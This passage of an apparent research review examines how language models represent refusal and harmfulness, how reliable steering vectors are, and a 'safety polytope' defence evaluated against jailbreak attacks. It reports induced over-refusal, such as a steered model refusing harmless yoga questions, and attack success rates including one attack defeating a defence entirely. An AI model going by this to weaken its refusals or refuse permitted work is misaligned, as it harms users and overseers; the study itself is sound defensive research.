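They therefore proposed a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either from the activations leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that come close to passing and still affect refusal, though the effect weakened with each further direction. Cosine is a slightly awkward measure here because removing a direction can also shorten the activation vector. For example, removing the first coordinate of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), which has the same projection on the second axis, but its cosine with that axis rises from 0.8 to 1. With thousands of dimensions, one direction usually contributes little to the length, so the distortion is probably small.

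A bigger concern is that a search for effective vectors may find some that work through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, as in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they fitted all the directions to the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

### What safety training changes

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how safety training changes a model's activations instead of searching for effective vectors. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse disguised harmful requests and recorded its activations on the same prompts before and after training. They fitted the linear map $Wh + b$ that best predicts the new activation from the old one, $h$. If training had only shifted every activation by the same amount, $W$ would be the identity matrix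 $I$, so $W - I$ describes how the shift depends on the activation. Singular value decomposition splits $W - I$ into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the shift each explains.

With supervised training, one direction explained almost all of the shift in each of the first ten layers, and the number of directions needed peaked around layer 20. In later layers, the top-ranked direction and a difference-based direction like Arditi and colleagues' both predicted refusal with high accuracy. In one example, the top-ranked direction responded mainly to the harmful subject of the request.

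The smaller directions responded to the request's framing. One in layer 14 responded to "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and tended to weaken the main refusal direction in later layers. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts, and slightly strengthened the main direction.

The decomposition always produces perpendicular directions, so the right angles between them are not a finding about the model. The method also misses anything that training did not change, such as an existing ability to recognise toxic text. Stronger evidence for several directions comes from Pan and colleagues' finding that, in each layer, the best of the first 100 directions predicted refusal almost as well as the difference-based direction, although all 100 were nearly perpendicular to it. Picking the best of 100 inflates the result, but when they did the same with directions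 taken directly from the trained model's activations, none predicted refusal well. They suggest that the difference-based direction is a blend of several features.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides danger. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether all these refusals share a direction. They assembled 11 sets of prompts from four existing collections. Seven concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. The other four contain requests that are incomplete (a user forgets to attach a file), have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks (a text-only model is asked for a painting), or treat it as a person (a user asks about its childhood). For each set, they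 computed a difference of means between 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones.

In Gemma-2-9B-it, cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. They averaged 0.71 among the seven safety directions, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were the closest pair, at 0.92. The direction for incomplete requests was almost perpendicular to the one from a collection designed to study over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

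These differences are larger than sampling noise, because fresh samples of the same kind of prompt gave directions with cosines of about 0.97 or more. Ten of the 11 directions also shared a pool of harmless prompts, which tends to make directions look more alike, as it did in Reblitz-Richardson's control experiment. So the kinds of refusal may differ more than the cosines indicate.

Joad and colleagues then steered the model along each direction and counted how many of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts it refused. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal percentages for Gemma in each group of directions. Strength is the multiple of the unit vector that they added.

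| Strength | Refusal of harmful prompts, 7 safety directions | Over-refusal, 7 safety directions | Refusal of harmful prompts, 4 other directions | Over-refusal, 4 other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97 | 21–29 | 89–95 | 20–24 |
| 30 | 95–99 | 56–82 | 91–96 | 38–40 |
| 60 | 99–100 | 96–100 | 94–100 | 47–71 |
| 100 | 100 | 98–100 | 98–100 | 88–97 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that every direction produces nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so that steering works like a single control knob. Their main comparison for Gemma uses a strength of 100, at which the model refuses almost everything, so any two directions that get that far will look alike. The lower strengths are better evidence. The four other directions gave roughly the same rates at 60 as the safety directions did at 30, so they seem to produce a similar trade-off but need more strength to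 do it. None of the directions kept the model from refusing harmless requests as the strength increased.

The figures for weak steering are hard to interpret. Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group. With steering at a strength of 10, the model refused about 94% of the harmful prompts but less than a quarter of the harmless ones, and steering towards refusal shouldn't lower the refusal rate for harmless prompts. One exception was steering Qwen-7B-Chat along the direction for incomplete requests, which left both rates at about 50%.

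The choice of direction had a clearer effect on how the model refused. Joad and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons given in 25 steered replies per direction. When Gemma was steered along the directions for unsupported and humanising requests, all of its replies cited its limits as an AI. Along the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear. In one example, the steered model responds to a question about how to steal money from an old lady by saying it can't understand the question. The reasons matched the directions less closely in Llama and Qwen, where steering along the humanising direction most often produced a refusal on safety grounds.

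These differences could come from the topics of the prompts, since requests for help with crimes are about different things from requests for paintings. Joad and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Each of the 11 sets covers many topics, and all include politics and law. They also rewrote the prompts behind some directions to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, two had no effect in the intended direction, and three raised safety-based refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance. The directions probably reflect the reason for refusing to some extent, but one clear result out of six only weakly supports the researchers' view that they mainly reflect that reason.

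### Shared and specialised latents

Joad and colleagues explain the combination of different directions and similar effects by a shared core. Some simple algebra shows how this could work. Suppose the direction for each kind of refusal is

$$u_i = a\,c + b\,s_i$$

where $c$ is common to all kinds, $s_i$ belongs to one kind, and all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. If $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, each $u_i$ also has length 1, and the cosine between any two of them is $a^2$. The average cosine across all 55 pairs is 0.55, which gives $a \approx 0.74$. A push of 100 along any of the directions is then also a push of 74 along $c$. If $c$ determines whether the model refuses and $s_i$ determines what reason it gives, steering would produce the observed pattern.

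The real directions are less regular than this, since the safety directions cluster together. The overlap alone is weak evidence for a core, because computing the directions with a shared pool of harmless prompts can itself create a common component.

Joad and colleagues looked for the core more directly using existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma, each with 16,384 latents. They examined the activation just before the model's reply begins. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Averaging the directions of the top ten latents gave a vector that steered the model much as the original direction did. Randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects.

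They then compared the top 1,000 latents for each of the 11 kinds. They describe a small core, about 5% of the dictionary, that appears in every list and includes latents for harmful or prohibited content. They also describe a tail of latents that appear in only one or a few lists, including some for predicting exact future events or transcribing audio.

They report a core of 893 latents in layer 20 that appear in all 11 lists, but that count can't be right, because their table of overlaps shows two lists that share only 767. Even 767 out of 1,000 would be a lot, but the lists are very long for a method in which only a few latents are active at once. If fewer than 1,000 latents distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, the rest of each list could overlap for reasons unrelated to refusal. Repeating the procedure with arbitrary groups of prompts would show how much overlap to expect.

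The meaning of the core latents is also uncertain. Joad and colleagues had a language model label each latent from the prompts that activated it most, and the label for latent 7137 varied with the dataset. The language model labeled it a detector of requests with missing material in the combined data, of requests for malware and personal information in the crime prompts, and of requests to transcribe attached media in the prompts about unsupported tasks. A larger sparse autoencoder might split it into narrower latents. A latent like this could belong to the core because it responds to requests the model tends to decline, whatever the reason.

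### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

All of these directions lie in activation space. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, mainly studied weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to compute its activations. Activations change with each prompt, but weights stay the same until someone trains the model again. The change in weights from a round of training can also be treated as a set of vectors with its own main directions.

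Some proposed defences assume that safety occupies a subspace of the weights, meaning all the combinations of a limited set of directions. If so, a developer could keep a model safe while it learned new skills by preventing later training from changing that subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its safety-trained version and used the main directions of the difference as the candidate subspace. They then trained the models further, either on maths problems or on harmful replies.

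The changes from harmful training lay in the candidate subspace no more than the changes from maths training did, and neither lay in it more than in a random subspace of the same size. But the parts of the changes along the main directions affected both maths ability and harmfulness more than random parts of equal size did. Any training seems to be effective along these directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also trained the models on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the change that lay in the subspace. This made the models less harmful but also worse at maths.

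A safety subspace might still exist somewhere else. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between the main subspaces of different weight changes:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top} Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

The columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, and $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the numbers of columns. The numerator adds up the squared cosines between each vector in one set and each in the other. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. The researchers expected that if safety had its own subspace, safety training and harmful training would overlap most, since they push the same behaviour in opposite directions. Instead, the overlap was greatest between maths training and harmful training or, in models trained only for safety, between maths training and safety training.

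This is good evidence against the subspaces that the proposed defences rely on, but weaker evidence that no safety subspace exists. A small part of a weight change could greatly affect safety without appearing among the change's main directions.

In a separate test, Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations on maths problems with activations on two collections of harmful text. The two harmful collections sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the maths problems. The researchers conclude that safety is not linearly separable, but the test can't show this. Suppose harmful prompts have the activations (3, 1) and (3, −1), and harmless prompts have (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Both groups span the whole plane and have the horizontal axis as their main direction, so the overlap is 1 whether one compares the main directions or the full subspaces. Yet the vertical axis separates the groups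 perfectly. The overlap measure ignores which side of the origin the points are on, which is what a probe uses to tell the groups apart.

The results for weights therefore don't contradict the work on refusal directions. Weights that serve many purposes can still produce activations in which one direction tracks refusal.

### Harmfulness, refusal and values

Arditi and colleagues' contrast could not separate the harmfulness of a request from the model's refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), separated them by adding harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They also compared two positions in the prompt, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. These differ because a chat prompt ends with a few tokens that mark the end of the user's message.

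At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the refused harmful requests than to the accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model refused, and the accepted harmful requests were closer to the accepted harmless ones. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

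The difference of means at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides. The cosine may be low partly because the two directions are measured at different positions. Adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction doesn't change it.

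The second result is less informative than it looks, because "No" is also a typical word of refusal. In a more revealing case from the slides, the model answers "Certainly" when asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm, and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". Read literally, the new answer denies that a bomb could cause harm, so the direction probably just favours words like "No". When a reader raised this problem in the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post about the work, the researchers replied that "refusal" is mainly a functional label. The direction may produce the words of refusal without any representation of declining to answer.

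A result from Joad and colleagues complicates this account. They computed the difference in mean activations between harmless requests that a model refused and those it answered. Both groups are harmless, so the difference should isolate refusal. Its cosine similarity with the usual direction, which compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, was only about 0.10. The usual direction therefore seems to represent a good deal of harmfulness as well as refusal, even near the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses or answers. The studies used different models, and the balance between harmfulness and refusal may vary between models.

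The two studies agree more on how much refusal varies. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. That consistency fits the high cosine similarities between most of Joad and colleagues' safety directions. The lower similarities mostly involve requests that a model declines for reasons other than harm.

Separating harmfulness from refusal has practical uses. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness groups to build a detector that performed about as well as, and sometimes better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to flag unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) links the two directions during training to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably.

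The act of refusing a request and the judgment that it is harmful are both different from having a value. Someone who wanted to hurt people would also need to judge accurately what is harmful. Refusing doesn't show concern about harm either. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to one model, it declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

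A model that valued avoiding harm would use its judgment of harm to decide what to do, and refusal would often be the wrong choice. For example, telling someone which cleaning products are dangerous to mix could keep them safe. The model would also need to refuse for the right reason, unlike the steered Gemma that refused a question about theft because it supposedly couldn't understand it. Zhao and colleagues' steering results suggest that the judgment of harm influences what a model does, since adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse. But they tested only refusals and one-word verdicts, and concern about harm would also have to shape the answers a model gives when it agrees to help.

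## What steering does and does not show about a direction

Much of the evidence for refusal and harmfulness directions comes from steering. Adding a vector can make a model refuse more often or answer more honestly, but concluding that the vector is how the model represents refusal or honesty requires three assumptions, any of which may be false: that the vector works on most inputs and not only on average, that very different vectors wouldn't work just as well, and that steering puts the model in states it could have reached on its own.

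Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain which conclusions a steering experiment supports. If changing an activation changes how often a model refuses, researchers can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions they tested. This doesn't show that they have found the mechanism behind refusal, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Several explanations may predict the same result in every test so far, so choosing between them takes a different kind of test.

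### Average effects and individual inputs

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 datasets about personality, attitudes and risky behaviour. Each question has two possible answers, one of which expresses the target behaviour. The steering vector is the mean activation at the answers that express the behaviour minus the mean activation at the other answers. They added seven multiples of the vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose as the multiple increased. On some questions the preference fell, so the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour. In several datasets this happened on almost half the questions.

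Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. The target answer was A as often as B, so a preference for one letter should have cancelled out of the vector. Yet the vector for one dataset on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, worked better when the target answer was B, and the vector for a dataset on self-awareness worked better when it was A. The letter is unrelated to either trait, so these vectors' effects depend on more than the traits they are named after.

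Braun investigated why steering is so uneven, using 36 datasets of this kind and one of the same models, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Braun computed each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. If $y^+$ is the target answer and $y^-$ the other one, the effect of steering on a question is

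$$\Delta m = m_{\text{steered}} - m, \qquad m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

An effect of $\Delta m$ multiplies the odds of the target answer by $e^{\Delta m}$. One dataset measures preference for immediate rewards by offering the model $10 now or $100 in a week. If the odds of choosing the $10 were 1 to 4, an effect of 2.12 would raise them to about 2 to 1. Braun measured reliability by the share of questions with a negative $\Delta m$.

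On the six most steerable behaviours, the mean effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, and steering backfired on 9.5 to 22.5% of questions. On the six least steerable, it backfired on about half of the questions. Across all the datasets, it backfired on 29 to 43% of questions, depending on the prompts used to compute the vectors.

These figures include any drop in $m$, however small, so they don't show that steering changed a third of the answers for the worse. A positive effect doesn't necessarily mean that the answer changed. Answering a questionnaire is also different from engaging in the behaviour it asks about. For example, one dataset measures willingness to manipulate people by asking the model whether it would promise to be open about its motives, but answering "No" under steering is not itself manipulation.

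### Why some behaviours are easier to steer

Each training question gives one difference between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector $s$ is the average of these differences. Braun found that steering worked better when the differences pointed in similar directions, measured by their average cosine with $s$.

Suppose one behaviour has the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1), and another has (1, 4) and (1, −4). All four have the same length. The first pair averages to (4, 0), which has a cosine of 0.97 with each difference. The second pair averages to (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.24 with each difference, because the 4 and −4 cancel. Adding (1, 0) to an activation would leave it far from where the target answer would have put it.

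If all the differences have length $L$, their average cosine with the steering vector $s$ is $\lVert s\rVert / L$. Braun reports that the typical difference was about twice as long as $s$ for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Lengths varied fairly little within a dataset, so the average cosine was roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. Even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference is about 60° from $s$.

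The other predictor is how well the activations for the two answers separate along the steering direction. Braun divided the gap between their average projections by their typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

In the earlier example of considerate and inconsiderate sentences, the average projections were 6.4 and 1.4 and the variances were 1.48 and 0.52, so $d'$ = 5. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount. If both groups are narrow, a shift equal to the gap between their averages puts nearly every activation among those for the target answer. If the groups are wide and overlap, an activation's position along the line is a poor guide to the answer, so shifting it is less likely to change the answer.

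Directions fitted by a classifier separated the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that those behaviours have a clear direction that the difference of means misses, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and measured separation on the same activations. By Cover's result, a hyperplane can separate that many points in that many dimensions under almost any labels.

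Braun concludes that behaviours are hard to steer when a single direction can't approximate how the model represents them. The results also allow a simpler explanation. Suppose that in the differences (1, 4) and (1, −4), the first coordinate represents the behaviour and the second represents the answer letter. Averaging them gives (1, 0), which is the behaviour's direction, but their agreement is low because the letter dominates each difference.

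Another of Braun's results suggests caution about the measure. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts raised the agreement between differences but didn't clearly improve steering. The differences may have agreed more because they all reflected the added text. Braun tested every vector on prompts without these additions, which may have put the vectors trained with them at a disadvantage. Still, agreement seems more useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format than for comparing formats.

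### Several vectors for one behaviour

Braun computed steering vectors from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet every format produced a positive average effect, none was clearly best, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one format tended to be easy to steer with the others.

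If two nearly perpendicular vectors promote honest answers about equally well, their success is no reason to call either one "the" honesty direction. A researcher who tried only one format would find one vector that worked and have no sign of the others. A reported cosine between an honesty direction and a fairness direction could also change with the prompts used to compute them.

The vectors had similar average effects, but their effects on individual questions differed. For some pairs of formats, the effects were negatively correlated, so one vector tended to work where the other didn't. This can happen because the direction in which a score rises fastest, its gradient $g$, can differ between questions. A small push $v$ changes the score by approximately $g \cdot v$. Suppose $g$ is (3, −1) on one question and (−1, 3) on another. The vector (1, 0) changes the two scores by 3 and −1, while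 (0, 1) changes them by −1 and 3. The vectors are perpendicular and have the same average effect, but each lowers the score that the other raises.

Some pairs of vectors do not succeed and fail on the same questions, which suggests that no shared component produces their entire effect. With a cosine of 0.07, the vectors could still share a small component, about a quarter of each vector's length if the rest of the two vectors were perpendicular. A common core of this kind might explain why different refusal directions produce a similar trade-off.

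Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in an activation into the resulting change in the model's outputs. If the later layers ignore some direction $v_0$, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Suppose that pushing a model's activations along a direction $v_0$ does not change its outputs. Then pushing along $v$ and pushing along $v + v_0$ have the same effect, and no test of the outputs can determine which of the two represents the trait. This holds only for small pushes, and only if a direction like $v_0$ exists.

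Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They steered five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, using two vectors for each: a difference of means and the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 across traits, but the resulting texts' scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations on each trait. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. In another test, they added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 and found little change, but vectors that short might have no effect anyway.

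In the studies of Schwartz's values, some methods steered well with vectors that had almost none of the predicted circular arrangement. This is another reason not to infer from successful steering that the vectors have a predicted structure.

### Curved representations

Steering can also push a model into states that it never reaches on its own. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week on a circle of radius 1, with one day at (1, 0) and another close to (−1, 0). Adding a growing multiple of the difference of means moves the state from one day to the other in a straight line. This line passes near the centre, which is far from every day, instead of following the circle through the days in between.

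*The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, demonstrates the problem with a simple simulation of a car in a valley. Goodfire's researchers trained a network to predict the next image of the car from the current image and an action. The activations for different car positions formed a curved string, with neighbouring positions next to each other. When the researchers moved an activation along the string, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line, the image became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place because the line crossed another part of the string.

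*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the car network, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs, against 0.06 for straight-line distances. The 0.99 is partly a product of the method, because the "outputs" in this comparison were probabilities that the researchers computed from the same activations, so the predicted images are better evidence.

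They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on simple questions about days, months, letters and ages, using the model's probabilities for each answer as the outputs. They fitted one curve to the average activations and another to the normal outputs, then replaced the model's activation with successive points along each path. The table gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve, and how far the steered outputs departed from that curve in total.

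| Task | Correlation, curved path | Correlation, straight path | Departure, curved path | Departure, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* (2026) compares a curved and a straight path from Monday to Friday in a model's activations. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curved path, but on the straight path the model sometimes favoured words that aren't days. Both paths begin and end at the same activations, so the choice of path affects only the steps in between. For a value such as caution, that choice would matter when trying to make a model slightly more cautious, rather than as cautious as the examples used to build the vector.

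Straight-line steering can also reach its target while changing something else. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution's mean and standard deviation. Activations for means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, lay along a curve. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 brought the predicted mean to 500 but made the standard deviation much too large. Steering along the curve moved the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100. Both methods would have looked successful if only the mean had been checked.

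The same study shows that a property can be easy to decode without having a single direction. A set of linear probes, one for each mean, identified the mean with 87 to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 became less accurate further along the curve. A short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, so a direction that works well near the training examples can fail elsewhere.

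Following the curve keeps the steered activations close to ones the model produces, so steering is less likely to change the output through a process the model doesn't normally use. Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the reverse by searching for activations that would move the outputs along their normal curve. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were. However, the search covered only 32 directions in which normal activations vary a lot, which makes a match easier to find.

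It isn't clear how far these results apply to values. Sarfati and colleagues studied only numbers, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to future work. Their curve-fitting relied on knowing in advance that Tuesday follows Monday, or that 40 lies between 30 and 50. Fitting a curve for fairness would require examples in a known order, but people disagree about which of two unequal divisions is fairer.

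### The case for steering vectors

The average effects are real, since Braun measured them on questions that were not used to compute the vectors. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that steering doesn't need perfect linearity, only places in the network where adding a vector has predictable effects, which is compatible with curvature. Goodfire accepts that linear steering works well where the underlying geometry is linear, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of capability under strong steering by how far the straight path has moved outside the region of typical activations. On that account, weak steering can be useful even if strong steering breaks the model.

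Developers can also predict some failures before steering by computing agreement and separation from the training activations, and can avoid using a vector where both are low. Braun's evidence for this is correlational and comes from one model, but Tan and colleagues found that mostly the same datasets were steerable in both models they tested. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed prompts into types by their geometry. The most common type accounts for 30 to 90% of failures, depending on the model family, and occurs when the activation has a negative projection on the steering direction. The paper attributes these failures to the model not encoding the concept for that prompt, though a negative projection could also mean that the prompt strongly expresses the opposite.

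Better testing can prevent some overconfidence too. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chooses a steering strength that keeps the loss of capability within limits, and fixes that strength before the final test. It also directly measures how steering one behaviour affects another, instead of inferring this from the cosine between their vectors.

Failed steering doesn't prove that a direction is irrelevant. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined medical errors by language models and found that adding a fixed vector did not correct errors that could be decoded from the activations. But erasing the decoded direction reduced performance by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the direction was entangled with computation the model needed for the task.

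## Safety as a boundary: half-spaces, polytopes and probes

Adding a refusal vector changes every activation by the same amount, whether or not it is unsafe. With a boundary between safe and unsafe activations, a developer would know when to intervene and how far to move the activation. A single hyperplane sets a threshold on a weighted sum of features, so enough tact could make up for any amount of dishonesty. A polytope avoids this by combining several hyperplanes, each of which can rule out an activation on its own.

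### The safety polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, built a defence called SaP (Safety Polytope) on this idea. A learned encoder turns an activation into a list of features $f$, and the activation counts as safe if

$$\phi_k \cdot f \le \xi_k \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, K$$

Each inequality defines a half-space. The vector $\phi_k$ sets the orientation of its boundary, and $\xi_k$ is the limit. The safe region is the overlap of all $K$ half-spaces, and its flat sides are called facets. Suppose there are only two features, deceit and cruelty, with limits of 4 and 3. A reply at (6, 0) is unsafe because it exceeds the limit on deceit, and its lack of cruelty doesn't offset that. In practice each $\phi_k$ can combine many features, so a low value on one feature can sometimes offset a high value on another within the same inequality.

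The researchers don't choose the facets by hand. They label text as safe or unsafe, then adjust the vectors and limits to reduce

$$\sum_{i\ \text{safe}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\kappa+\phi_k\cdot f_i-\xi_k\big]_+ \;+\; \sum_{i\ \text{unsafe}}\big[\kappa-\phi_{z(i)}\cdot f_i+\xi_{z(i)}\big]_+$$

where $[t]_+$ is $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A safe example adds nothing to the total if it clears every facet by a margin of at least $\kappa$. An unsafe example only has to violate one facet, $z(i)$, by that margin. With $\kappa = 1$, a safe reply at (3.5, 0) adds 1 + 3.5 − 4 = 0.5 although it is inside the region, so training pushes the deceit facet outwards. An unsafe reply at (6, 0) adds nothing. The facet $z(i)$ is usually the one that the example violates most, but the algorithm reassigns some examples at random so that a few facets don't do all the work. Further terms keep the vectors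 short and most of the features at zero.

When an activation falls outside the region, SaP looks for the smallest total change to its coordinates that satisfies every inequality. If the two features were the activation itself, (6, 0) would move to (4, 0). The model computes its next token from the altered activation, and SaP repeats the check for each new token. The formal version leaves activations already inside the region unchanged. The implementation approximates the formal version with 100 small steps that balance the size of the change against the remaining violations, so the result can still lie outside the region.

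### The argument from constrained decisions

Chen and colleagues use decision theory to argue for a polytope. In a Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly chooses actions that lead from one state to the next, following a rule called its policy. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. A constrained Markov decision process also assigns costs to actions and requires the expected total of each cost to stay within a budget $\xi$.

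If $f(x,a)$ lists the features of taking action $a$ in state $x$, the expected feature totals of a policy $\pi$ are

$$F(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t f(x_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later tokens less weight. Now assume that the cost of an action is a weighted sum of its features, $\phi \cdot f$. The expected total cost of a policy is then $\phi \cdot F(\pi)$. Take several safe policies $\pi_i$ and any weights $\lambda_i$ that are non-negative and add up to 1. Since each $\phi \cdot F(\pi_i)$ is at most $\xi$,

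$$\phi\cdot\sum_i\lambda_iF(\pi_i)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi\cdot F(\pi_i)\le\xi$$

Any policy whose feature totals equal such an average is therefore safe too, and the set of all these averages is a polytope. Lindner and colleagues showed this in 2024. The result is attractive because it requires only examples of safe behaviour and no knowledge of the costs.

The cost formula assumes that cost is a weighted sum of features. Suppose two cleaning products are dangerous only in combination, so that the cost is the product $f_1f_2$. A policy with the features (1, 0) and one with (0, 1) both have zero cost, but a policy that always has the features (0.5, 0.5) has a cost of 0.25. Chen and colleagues defend linearity by citing the linear representation hypothesis. But even if every concept has a direction, harm could still depend on combinations of concepts in a way that no weighted sum captures.

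The theorem concerns averages over everything a policy would write, whereas SaP checks one activation at a time. A policy can stay within its safety limits on average and still occasionally write something terrible. The theorem also gives no reason to think that a point between two safe activations is safe. I would treat the argument as a reason to try polytopes and rely mostly on the experiments to judge whether they work.

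### How well the polytope works

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on three chat models against nine kinds of attack, meaning prompts designed to extract harmful replies. They recorded each model's activations at layer 20 while it replied to three of the most effective kinds, and labelled every token of a harmful reply as unsafe. The table gives the average success rate of all nine attacks, the success rate of Adaptive Attack, which they kept out of training, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each cell gives the percentage without SaP, then with it.

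| Model | All nine attacks | Adaptive Attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9 → 0.3 | 60 → 2 | 45.8 → 45.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8 → 3.3 | 100 → 14 | 63.4 → 63.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6 → 11.8 | 100 → 100 | 52.7 → 52.7 |

SaP reduced the success rates of most attacks to nearly zero without lowering MMLU scores. For Qwen2, the average success rate of eight attacks fell from 18.5% to 0.8%, but the ninth, Adaptive Attack, still succeeded every time.

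Some of the success may come from incoherent replies, which would normally count as failed attacks. Chen and colleagues report that SaP can make Ministral incoherent under many of the attacks. They also tried using the same polytope to refuse, by replacing the next token with "Sorry" whenever an activation fell outside it. Ministral's MMLU score dropped to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the polytope evidently puts many harmless questions outside the safe region. Steering hides these errors, presumably because the shifts are too small to change multiple-choice answers.

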